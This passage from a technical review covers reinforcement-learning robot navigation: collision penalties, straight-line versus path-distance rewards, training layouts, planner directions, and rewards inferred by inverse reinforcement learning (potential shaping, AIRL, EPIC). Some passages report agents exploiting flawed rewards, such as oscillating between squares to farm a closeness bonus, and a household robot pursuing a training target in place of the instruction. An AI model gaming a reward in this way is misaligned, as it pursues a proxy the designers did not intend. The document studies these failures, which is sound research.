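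How much reward an agent loses by colliding also depends on whether the episode continues. Bono and colleagues deducted 0.1 for each collision and 0.01 for each step, so a collision increased the agent's total reward if it saved more than ten steps. Lee and colleagues used the same deductions, but a collision also ended the episode, in which the agent could have reached up to 32 goals for a reward of 1 each. For most of the episode, losing the remaining rewards was a far stronger deterrent than the deduction.

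The best agent reached the first goal in 92.8% of episodes in new buildings and averaged about 21 of the 32 goals, with 3.6 collisions per kilometre. It used a camera and a separate network that estimates depth from the image. An agent trained the same way but without the depth estimates had 8.7 collisions per kilometre. Earlier work had reported nearly perfect results for this method in simulated buildings, but under a looser rule that didn't count collisions, so its success rates didn't reflect this weakness.

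Lee and colleagues also tested a different policy, trained on recorded routes, on a real wheeled robot. The version trained only on simulated routes had 31 collisions per kilometre in simulation and 196 on the robot. The real test had only 20 episodes, in other buildings and with a different camera, so the sixfold increase can't be attributed to collision physics alone. The result still shows that simulation can badly underestimate how often a robot will hit something, even when the simulator penalises every contact it detects.

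*Image2Sim* (2026), which generates simulated environments with a neural network, still supports sliding as a deliberate feature and describes it as physically plausible. It also checks whether the agent is stuck, defined as moving less than 0.1 m and turning less than 15 degrees over four steps. Some real robots may scrape along a smooth wall without stopping. But if a robot's bumper cuts the motors, a policy trained with sliding would need another test with sliding off before anyone could trust its score.

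## Distance rewards and policies that fail on a new kind of layout

A policy can crash in a new building even when the simulator's physics is accurate and every simulated wall stops the robot. One suspected cause is the distance reward. If the reward measures straight-line distance and the training maps are open halls, a policy can earn nearly all of the reward by heading for the goal and swerving around obstacles, a strategy that leads it into a wall in a maze.

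### The cost of a detour

The rule barely hinders the robot in an open hall. If a round pillar stands between the robot and the goal, the robot gets steadily closer to the goal as it follows the pillar's edge to the far side, so it never loses any distance reward. But a long wall can force the robot to move away from the goal first. On the six-room floor plan, a robot driving from A to B increases its straight-line distance to the goal by about 1.7 m before it gets any closer.

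A harsher example shows what training has to overcome. Suppose the robot stands against a wall, the goal is 2 m away on the other side, and the way round takes 100 steps of 0.1 m. The first 40 steps each increase the straight-line distance by 0.1 m and the remaining 60 each reduce it by 0.1 m. (On a real route, many steps would change it by less.) Without discounting, the distance terms add up to −4 + 6 = +2. With a discount of 0.99 per step, they are

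first 40 steps: −0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) / 0.01 = −3.31

last 60 steps: 0.1 × 0.99⁴⁰ × (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) / 0.01 = +3.03

The total is −0.28, so a robot that stays at the wall and gets 0 does better. A goal bonus G on the last step is worth 0.99⁹⁹ × G, or 0.37G, at the start, so the detour is better if G is above about 0.76. If the wall is 1 m ahead of the robot at the start, the robot can instead collect 0.96 by driving up to the wall and staying there, which raises the threshold to about 3.3. Habitat's bonus of 10 is well above both thresholds.

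With a bonus of the usual size, the best policy takes the detour, but training may never find it. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) describes this as a problem of local optima. A distance reward leaves the best outcome unchanged but creates policies where learning gets stuck, because every small change in behaviour lowers the return. The robot at the wall first has to lose 3.31, and it comes out ahead only when it gets the bonus.

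The training method adds to the difficulty. Jestel and colleagues trained their wheeled robot with PPO, using settings that multiply an unexpected gain by (0.99 × 0.95)ᵏ when crediting an action taken k steps earlier. For a bonus 99 steps later, this factor is about 0.002. They also updated the policy from 64-step stretches, so the bonus would fall outside the stretch that contains the start of the detour. The first steps of the detour get credit only if the critic already assigns a high value to the opening in the wall, which it can learn only from episodes in which the robot got through.

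Open training maps contain no such episodes. Every example the critic receives fits the rule that closer in a straight line is better.

### Measuring distance along the path

Rewarding the agent for reducing the path distance removes the loss. On the same detour, each step shortens the remaining path by 0.1 m, so every distance term is positive and they add up to 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = +6.34.

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) points out that the training program needs a complete map to calculate path distance, but the robot doesn't need one after training. In the paper's experiments, the agent failed completely without the distance term. The term may only be necessary at first, though. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* reports that the term leads the agent to the goal early in training, and that the agent keeps going there after engineers phase it out.

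*ScanDreamer* (2026) trains a small drone and calculates the path distance on the map the drone has built so far. If the drone flies into a dead end, the newly observed wall lengthens the remaining path, and the step that reveals the wall gets a penalty. Flying in and out therefore earns no net reward.

A reward based on path distance doesn't prevent all aimless movement. *Think before Go* (2026) notes that the reward is still local, and that agents can oscillate in ambiguous corridors or after a wrong turn, when their net progress is small and noisy.

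*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares the two distances with everything else the same. The agent starts in one corner of a small grid and has to reach the opposite corner through the single opening in a line of wall or lava. It has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. Both rewards have a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so any difference in results had to come from learning. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

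| Barrier and view | No distance reward | Straight-line distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 56% | 45% | 84% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 44% | 45% | 79% |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 94% | 82% | 65% |

With lava, rewarding path distance helped a great deal, but rewarding straight-line distance didn't help. Without a distance reward, the agent's main problem was finding the opening, and the path-distance reward leads it directly there. The straight-line reward also led to more deaths. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes with that reward ended in the lava, compared with 29% with the path-distance reward and 23% with no distance reward.

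These deaths result from the form of reward used, which gives the agent the remaining distance as a reward when an episode ends, even if the agent ends it by stepping into lava. With straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway along the route gave a reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12. Dying still gives a lower total reward because the agent misses the reward for reaching the goal, but a policy has to learn this.

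With a wall instead of lava, path distance had no advantage. Three of the ten runs with the smaller view never learned the task, and their agents went in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward their formula gives at every step, even for standing still. They reversed its sign, but two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause is unknown.

The tasks are also easier than a maze. The shortest route from corner to corner through a single opening never leads away from the goal, so an agent has to increase its straight-line distance to the goal only if it has already gone past the opening. In a maze, the shortest route itself may lead away from the goal, as in the detour above.

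A separate test gave agents a bonus for getting closer but deducted nothing for moving away. None of the 20 agents learned either task. An agent could collect the bonus indefinitely by moving back and forth between two squares, so the agents were exploiting a flawed reward.

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that drones trained with path distance did much better than drones trained with straight-line distance in eight cluttered scenes that were not in the training data. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar's review, 43.75% of flights at the top speed of 9 m/s succeeded after training with path distance, and none succeeded after training with straight-line distance.

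### Five policies on four kinds of map

In these comparisons, researchers varied the reward. Jestel and colleagues first kept the reward the same and varied the training maps, which they generated in four ways:

- Open maps contain scattered obstacles of random size and shape.
- Mazes start with exactly one route between any two cells. The generator then removes some walls, which creates loops and leaves fewer dead ends.
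- Passage maps connect random points with corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- Tile maps consist of small tiles that have to fit their neighbours. They come in four styles: scattered obstacles, labyrinths, warehouses and caverns.

The maps were square, with sides of 10 to 20 m. The robot measured 0.32 by 0.24 m and had a laser scanner with a 270-degree field of view. Its policy also received the direction and distance to the goal. Besides the straight-line distance reward, the robot got a bonus for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions, for coming too close to obstacles and for abrupt changes in speed.

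They trained one specialist policy on each kind of map and a fifth policy on all four. Each policy trained for 100 million steps, with three random seeds. They tested each policy on 1,000 maps of each kind, ending a run after a collision or 51.2 seconds. The table shows the average success rates over the three seeds, with the average collision and timeout rates across all maps.

| Trained on | Open | Maze | Passage | Tile | Average | Collisions | Timeouts |
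|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open maps | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 49.2% | 0.1% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% | 8.7% | 24.6% |
| Passage maps | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Tile maps | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The straight-line reward can't fully explain why the open-map specialist crashed in 96.7% of maze runs, because all five policies trained with it. The maze specialist, trained with the same reward, got through 75.1% of mazes and collided in only 2.8%. Open maps and a straight-line reward together favour heading for the goal, but changing only the training maps was enough to make the policy learn something else.

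Nobody tested whether a reward based on path distance would have kept the open-map specialist from failing. It probably wouldn't have made much difference, since path distance in an open hall is nearly the same as straight-line distance.

Skills transferred much better from mazes to open maps than the other way round, though not perfectly. The maze specialist had learned to drive at a speed that suited corridors. When there were no walls nearby, it tended to overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out. This can explain only the timeouts, which ended 6.0% of its runs on open maps, while another 9.4% ended in a collision.

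The policy trained on all four kinds of map did best on average, and its results varied least between seeds, but its lead of 1.6 percentage points over the maze specialist is too small to interpret with three seeds. It did about as well as the specialists on their own maps, although it trained for the same number of steps as each of them and spent only about a quarter of its episodes on each kind of map.

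A single generator can provide part of the benefit if it's varied enough. The tile specialist, which trained on four styles of map, averaged 86.1%. Jestel and colleagues chose their mixture by hand and sampled the four generators equally, unlike methods that select training layouts automatically.

### Reward, memory and planner directions

In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained four new policies on all four kinds of map. They used the A* algorithm to calculate the shortest route to the goal and rewarded progress along it, measured by the distance to a point half a metre ahead on the route.

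Two of the policies also received the route as input, as directions for the next five half-metre segments. Two policies were recurrent, while the other two received three stacked scans. The table also includes the policy trained on all four kinds of map in the first experiment and a simple classical controller that follows the planned route at a fixed speed.

| Policy or controller | Open | Maze | Passage | Tile | Average |
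|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked scans, straight-line reward | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Stacked scans, path reward | 99.7% | 70.3% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Recurrent, path reward | 98.7% | 81.0% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Stacked scans, path reward, planner directions | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Recurrent, path reward, planner directions | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
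| Classical controller, 1.0 m/s | 99.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| Classical controller, 1.5 m/s | 97.6% | 34.0% | 68.1% | 46.8% | 61.7% |
| Classical controller, 2.0 m/s | 83.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 24.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the reward. Success in mazes was 76.7% with straight-line distance and 70.3% with path distance. With three seeds per policy, this difference isn't good evidence that the path reward did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

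A likely reason is partial observability. The path reward may favour a left turn in one place and a right turn in another, even though the scans and the direction to the goal are the same in both. A memoryless agent did benefit from path distance in the lava task, but that task's grid was only 9 squares wide, the start and goal never moved, and there was one opening to find.

Recurrence helped most in mazes, presumably because the policy could use earlier scans to get out of dead ends. The recurrent policies trained with different batch sizes and fewer parallel simulations, so memory may not account for the whole gain.

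Planner directions had by far the largest effect, raising maze success to 98.8%. Once the policy had them, recurrence no longer helped. But the planner had the exact map of each maze, so the 98.8% measures how well the policy follows a route planned by another program. The experiment didn't include outdated maps. If someone closed a door after the planner received its map, the directions could lead the policy to the closed door.

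The classical controller used the same planner. At 1.0 m/s, it did better on average than the learned policies without planner directions, but at higher speeds it crashed because it couldn't slow down before tight passages and sharp turns. The learned policies could drive at up to 3.0 m/s and braked where necessary. With planner directions, they reached the goal in about 7.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.4 seconds for the controller at its safe speed.

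Jestel and colleagues conclude that learned speed control is the main advantage of reinforcement learning here. That is fair for this controller, which drives at a fixed speed by design, but a classical controller that slows down for turns would be harder to beat.

The researchers also ran several of the policies on a physical robot without further training. The robot located itself on a map they had built beforehand. In an open arena with tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs, the policy trained on all four kinds of map reached its goal, although its training had included no such objects.

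Of the three policies tested in the maze-like arena, only the recurrent one reached the goal. This matches the pattern in simulation, but each policy ran only once, which is too few runs to estimate a success rate. The comparison also left out the policies that received directions from a planner, which had done best in simulation.

### Corridors, doors and pedestrians

Navigation policies still need varied training when a planner gives them directions. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to reach its goal without hitting walls or people. They gave every policy six waypoints from a planner and still found large differences between policies trained in different layouts. They trained the robot in simple layouts, such as a corridor, a door or a crossing, and tested it in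 three more complex ones, G, H and I, of which H combined the most elements.

| Training layouts | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing only | 92% | 70% | 96% |
| Door only | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Corridor, door and crossing | 96% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Three layouts, no crossing | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Three layouts, no door | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Three layouts, no crossing or door | 96% | 78% | 74% |

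The policy trained only at a crossing hit walls or other fixed obstacles in 28% of its runs in layout H, even though the planner's waypoints led around them. The open-map specialist in the previous experiments might likewise have kept crashing in mazes even if it had received directions from a planner.

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues argue that the training layouts need to contain the elements of the test layout, and that more layouts alone aren't enough. The last row supports this, since training on three layouts without a door or crossing gave worse results in H and I than training on the other sets of three. But leaving out only the door didn't worsen the results. The table appears to have one trained policy per row, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

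They then tested the policies in scans of a real supermarket and a real apartment. In the apartment, the policy trained on the corridor, door and crossing succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 84% for the policy trained there and only 43% for the one trained in the supermarket. The apartment policy succeeded only 64% of the time in layout H. The researchers see this as overfitting to one building. But the apartment policy did slightly better in the supermarket (78%) than the policy trained there (75%).

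This study also compared the learned policy with a standard robot navigation program. With 16 pedestrians in layout I, the policy succeeded in 80.5% of runs and the program in 62%. Most of the program's failures were timeouts, in which the robot stood still because it couldn't find a safe way forward. The policy never timed out but hit pedestrians in 19% of runs, so for many buildings it wouldn't be the better choice despite its higher success rate.

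### Do navigation agents learn a map?

A robot that remembered the layout it had driven through could plan its own detours. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) tested whether agents learn to do this. A recurrent agent saw 3D mazes from a first-person view and had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as many times as it could. Each time it reached the goal, it got 10 points and restarted in the same maze with the goal in the same place. Small rewards scattered through the maze encouraged exploration.

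An agent that remembers the maze should reach the goal faster after the first time. The researchers therefore divided the time an agent took to find the goal the first time by its average time on later visits. If an agent needs 300 steps at first and 100 on each later visit, the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent find it faster again.

When the agent was trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, the ratio was generally above 1. The agent used what it had found out, although it often took a longer route than necessary. When it was trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 new ones, the ratio was close to 1. Training on 100 mazes instead of 10 increased the average reward, but going from 100 to 1,000 did not improve it significantly. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned a general way of exploring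 but nothing about how to use a map.

The agents trained on 1,000 mazes were also tested in two very simple mazes, each with just two routes to the goal. They took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, no better than chance. The second figure has an uncertainty of 35.1 percentage points, so it wouldn't be convincing on its own.

In later experiments with another maze game, agents needed well over 10,000 training levels to do as well on new mazes as on familiar ones. A thousand levels may therefore have been too few, although the lack of improvement after 100 makes this less likely. The earlier experiment also tested only one network architecture, which is now old.

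More recent evidence shows that learned agents can build up knowledge of a layout, though whether they do seems to depend heavily on the network and the training. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained agents that sensed only their own movement, using ordinary networks with nothing designed for mapping, and concluded that maps emerge in their memories. The recurrent agent from 2025 kept its memory between attempts and its routes became shorter, which is the behaviour Dhiman and colleagues had looked for.

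### Lost skills and wrong goals

The open-map specialist's crashes in mazes are capability failures, not the result of skilfully pursuing the wrong objective, a short straight-line distance to the goal. A robot that pursued this objective well would drive to the reachable spot nearest the goal and stay there until time ran out, but the timeout rate in mazes was 0.0%. Crashing also ended the robot's chance of getting closer, so it did badly even by that objective.

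The maze specialist that circled the goal had the right destination but couldn't stop there, and the policy that kept returning to a dead end lacked memory. Both are capability failures, as are the collisions in the pedestrian study. The agents in Dhiman and colleagues' experiment also had a capability failure, but it affected one skill and not the whole task. They still reached the goal in new mazes but could no longer use what they had found out about its location.

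These experiments were unlikely to reveal that a policy had learned the wrong goal. Jestel and colleagues placed the goal at random and gave the policy its direction and distance, so no fixed place could stand in for the goal. Dhiman and colleagues trained some agents with the goal always in one spot, but tested them with the goal in that same spot. None of these researchers applied the formal test for goal-directed behaviour to their agents' routes.

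Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a harder case in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*. They trained a simulated household robot to copy recorded demonstrations, giving it images from a tour of the house and an instruction such as "Move to the bathroom." In one test in a two-floor house, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes that started in the region covered by training, but in none of the 20 that started from new places in the kitchen. The house was the same, so this was neither a topology shift nor a goal-placement shift.

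Chance can't plausibly explain such a difference, but the probe doesn't identify the cause. Chen and colleagues say the robot may have misinterpreted the tour, relied on a familiar route, or failed to execute the movements. Collisions and failed attempts to get through doorways, which occurred in their other navigation tests, would point to a capability failure. If the robot had driven smoothly to another room, a wrong goal would be more likely. The published result counts only successes, so it doesn't show how the robot failed.

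The same benchmark has stronger evidence of robots pursuing the wrong goal, but in handling objects rather than navigation. The researchers kept the training layouts and changed the instruction, asking the robot to reach for a different object or put something in a different place. In 700 episodes, the robot went for the wrong target 70.0% of the time and completed the requested task only 10.0% of the time. In one example, the researchers asked for the largest food item, an oatmeal box, but the robot reached for the bag of chips that had been the target in training.

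The robot could still reach for things. Each training layout came with a particular target, so the robot could predict what to do from the layout alone and ignore the instruction. This closely resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that the robot learned from correct demonstrations instead of a correct reward.

The policies also fail partly because they lack skill. When the researchers trained a policy with a red dot marking the requested target in the camera image, it still completed the task in only 24.9% of episodes and chose a wrong target in 43.9%. In a separate test, they varied the direction from which the robot approached two books in the demonstrations. The robot then chose the wrong book in 43.5% of episodes, down from 79.7%, but it completed the task no more often than before, in 10.1%.

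## Rewards inferred from behaviour and what happens when a wall moves

A robot that copies a recorded route can fail when a wall moves, because the old route may now lead into the wall. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by inferring a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, then training a new policy on that reward in the new layout. If the inferred reward captures where the demonstrator was going, the new policy can find a new route there. But some rewards that fit the demonstrations no longer lead the policy to that destination when the layout changes.

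### Why many rewards explain the same route

A reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Doubling a reward doesn't change which route is best either. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a larger and more troublesome family. Choose any number Φ(s) for each place s, called its potential, and add this term to the reward for each move from s to s′:

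γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any layout. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards along a route s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. If the last place has zero potential, or the route goes on forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same for every route from the same start, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

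*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe without further assumptions about the environment. It traces some well-known "bugs" in hand-written rewards to terms that don't have this form, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal with no deduction for moving away.

Engineers can use the theorem to speed up training, but for inverse reinforcement learning it means that demonstrations can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Most recent theory assumes an "entropy-regularised" expert, a demonstrator who acts partly at random and chooses better actions more often. This expert reveals more about the reward than one who always takes the best action, because the probabilities reflect how much worse the other actions are. Even so, knowing all these probabilities exactly determines the reward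 only up to potential shaping, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) explain in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They credit this result to several earlier papers, including Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The six-room floor plan has four possible moves in each room, so specifying a reward for every move in every room takes 24 numbers. The expert's behaviour supplies only 18 independent numbers, three per room, because the four move probabilities in each room add up to 1. The missing six correspond to the potentials of the six rooms.

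### A worked example

Shaping is harmless on the original map, but it can ruin an inferred reward when a wall moves. Suppose a robot starts at A on this map and has to reach G.

```
A ------ B ------ G
|                 |
C --- D --- E --- F
```

Entering G pays 1 and ends the episode, all other moves pay 0, and γ is 0.9. The value V of a place is the best return available from there. B and F are one move from the goal, so V(B) = V(F) = 1. A and E are two moves away, so V(A) = V(E) = 0.9. C and D are three moves away, so V(C) = V(D) = 0.81. (The quickest way from C is back through A.)

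Suppose the inferred reward is the advantage function for this map. The advantage of a move is its true reward plus the discounted value of the next place, minus the value of the current place. The inferred reward is therefore the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential Φ is the value function V.

| Move | Calculation | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
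| B to G | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| A to C | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 | −0.171 |
| C to D | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.081 |
| D to E | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0 |
| E to F | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
| F to G | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |

This reward works on the original map. The short route has a return of 0 and the long one has a negative return, so training a new policy on this reward favours the short route.

Then someone builds a wall between A and B, so the robot stays in A if it tries to move towards B. Suppose the inferred reward depends only on the place and the action. "In A, move towards B" still has a reward of 0, so pushing against the wall forever has a return of 0. The detour has a return of −0.171 + 0.9 × (−0.081) = −0.244. The best policy under the inferred reward is therefore to push against the wall forever. Under the true reward, the detour has a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and pushing has a return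 of 0.

The result is different if the reward is a function of the actual transition. Pushing against the wall is then a move from A to A, which earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 each time and −0.9 in total. The detour still returns −0.244, which is better by 0.656, the same margin as under the true reward. Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees this. The other version has no such guarantee because its entry for "move towards B" still includes the value of being in B, even though the move no longer leads there.

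More training or a more capable robot wouldn't help, because pushing against the wall is optimal under the faulty reward. With the straight-line distance reward, by contrast, a large enough goal bonus made the detour optimal.

### Rewards that depend only on the place

A reward that ignores actions has no entry for "move towards B" that could go out of date. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this restriction into a method called AIRL. It trains a policy and a classifier in alternation. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy:

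D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function. The policy gets a reward for steps that look like the expert's, so it gradually learns to imitate the expert.

If f can be any function of state and action, it ends up as the expert's advantage function, which is the kind of reward that failed in the example. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

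f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h accounts for the shaping, and engineers keep only g as the inferred reward. If actions have predictable outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant once training reaches the optimum.

The proof also requires a condition called decomposability. Two places are linked if the robot can reach both from some place in a single step, and these links must connect all the places on the map, directly or through other places. The six-room floor plan violates this condition if the robot has to change rooms at every step, because it then alternates between rooms A, C, E and rooms B, D, F. A false bonus for being in A, C or E doesn't affect its choices, since every route collects the bonus on every second step. But if the robot can later stand still, it can stay in A and collect the bonus at every step.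 Allowing it to stay in place during the demonstrations would satisfy the condition.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward can work under all dynamics (all the ways actions could lead from one state to another) only if it depends on state alone. This is correct for rewards that are functions of state and action. It is too strong for rewards that depend on the actual transition, because Ng and colleagues' theorem permits shaping those rewards under any dynamics.

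Fu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way round was on the left in the demonstrations and on the right in the test. They also inferred a reward from a four-legged "ant" robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. In both tasks, they trained a new policy on each inferred reward after the change. The table gives the scores from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over five runs, where higher is better.

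| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy, AIRL state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Old policy, copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, retraining on the inferred state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true reward. Without the state-only restriction, retraining on the inferred reward worked no better than reusing the copied policy. But the restriction alone was not enough. An earlier adversarial method, which classified whole routes instead of single steps, scored −41.8 with it and −40.2 without it.

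State-only rewards also can't express some things an engineer might want, such as a penalty for braking hard or using too much power, because these depend on the robot's actions. Fu and colleagues compared the two versions of AIRL on four standard tasks where nothing changed between training and test. The state-only version did somewhat worse on three of them. On the fourth, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, it scored 891.9 compared with the other version's 1,839.8, perhaps because the true reward in that task depends on more than the state.

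### A second test with less success

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, used the same kind of maze and got much worse results from AIRL. They trained new policies on several learned rewards, both in the original maze and after the wall had moved. The scores are measured with the true reward and averaged over nine runs. The last column gives each learned reward's distance from the true reward, from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (the maximum).

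| Reward used for training | Original maze | Moved wall | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned from reward labels | −5.47 | −6.30 | 0.03 |
| Learned from preferences between routes | −5.57 | −5.04 | 0.06 |
| AIRL, state-only | −27.3 | −22.7 | 0.40 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 | 0.89 |

The state-only reward failed even in the original maze, so the moved wall can't be the main cause. But the policy that AIRL trained together with this reward scored −5.43 in that maze, close to the −5.19 for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the steps this policy took but wrong for other steps. A new policy moves almost at random at first, so it soon reaches situations where the reward is wrong.

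This shows that an assumption of Fu and colleagues' theorem, that optimising the inferred reward produces the expert's policy, can fail in practice. It doesn't contradict the theorem itself. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree, but their test conditions can't have been identical, because even the true reward led to different scores in the maze with the moved wall. Anyone who uses AIRL should first use the inferred reward to train a new policy from scratch in the original layout, because a good score from the policy learned alongside the reward doesn't show that the reward can train a new one.

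The rewards learned from labels and preferences transferred well. One likely reason is that labels and preferences include information about bad routes, whereas demonstrations mostly show good ones. In this experiment, though, both came from a program with access to the true reward, and people would give less consistent answers.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a new policy on it, but a bad score may come from poor training instead of a poor reward. A good score can also be misleading. Suppose a learned reward correctly ranks a user's favourite of three destinations first but swaps the other two. The robot still goes to the favourite, so the test doesn't detect the error. If a locked door later blocks the way there, the robot goes to the destination the user likes least.

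Gleave and colleagues therefore developed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which produced the distances in the table. It first removes any potential shaping from each reward R:

C(R)(s, u, s′) = R(s, u, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

Here u is the action, E is an average, and S, U and S′ are a random place, action and next place. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, u, s′), but it lowers the average of R(s, U, S′) by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and converts it to a distance:

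D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The set can include moves that are impossible in the original layout. In the worked example, one such move is trying to go from A towards B and staying in A. The faulty reward gives this move 0, but correct shaping would give it −0.09, so the comparison can detect the error before anyone builds the wall.

The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the moves used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with random moves, 0.00005 with an expert's moves, and 0.397 with a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the largest distance because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves then strayed from the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored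 about −30 in both mazes.

A small distance also limits the regret, meaning how much true return a policy loses by optimising the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is larger if the optimal policies make moves that are rare in the comparison set. The bound applies under any dynamics, but it is very loose. For six rooms, four actions and equal weight on all combinations, K is at most 6² × 4 = 144. With γ = 0.9 and ‖R‖ = 1, the bound is 23,040 × D. If the most a robot can lose is 1, the bound is useful only when D is below about 0.00004. The maze results are therefore better evidence for EPIC than the theorem is. The main practical limitation is that engineers who need to learn a reward seldom have the true one to compare it with.

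### A reward for making the goal disappear

Learned rewards can also rely on incidental features of the training layouts, as policies do. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a clear example in a small grid world. The agent received a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network on an expert's routes to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move.

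They then checked which pixels affected the prediction. Nearly all the influence came from the image after the move, although the network would need the earlier image to know where the goal had been. The researchers suspected that the network had learned a different rule: the reward is 1 if no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. The two rules give the same rewards in training because the agent covers the goal on reaching it.

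The researchers confirmed this with handmade images. When they removed the goal from the grid, the network predicted a reward of about 1. When the agent reached one of two goals, the prediction was about 0, because the other goal was still visible. With many goals, the prediction was strongly negative.

This reward still worked in a new environment with goals in both corners, where policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The predicted reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object and never earn any true reward.

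A similar problem occurred in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network focused mostly on the score display. Removing the display made the network's predictions much noisier but harmed the policies less than one might expect. With the score visible, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, or 41% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned. Without it, the figures were 540 points and 58%. These results show that a large change in a reward's output may have little effect on behaviour, but the table gives only one score per setting, so they don't show that removing the display helped.

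All of these networks learned their rewards from the true reward for each step, not through inverse reinforcement learning. Michaud and colleagues expected this to give more accurate rewards than learning from human data, so it is more worrying that the networks learned the wrong rule.

### Demonstrations in more than one layout

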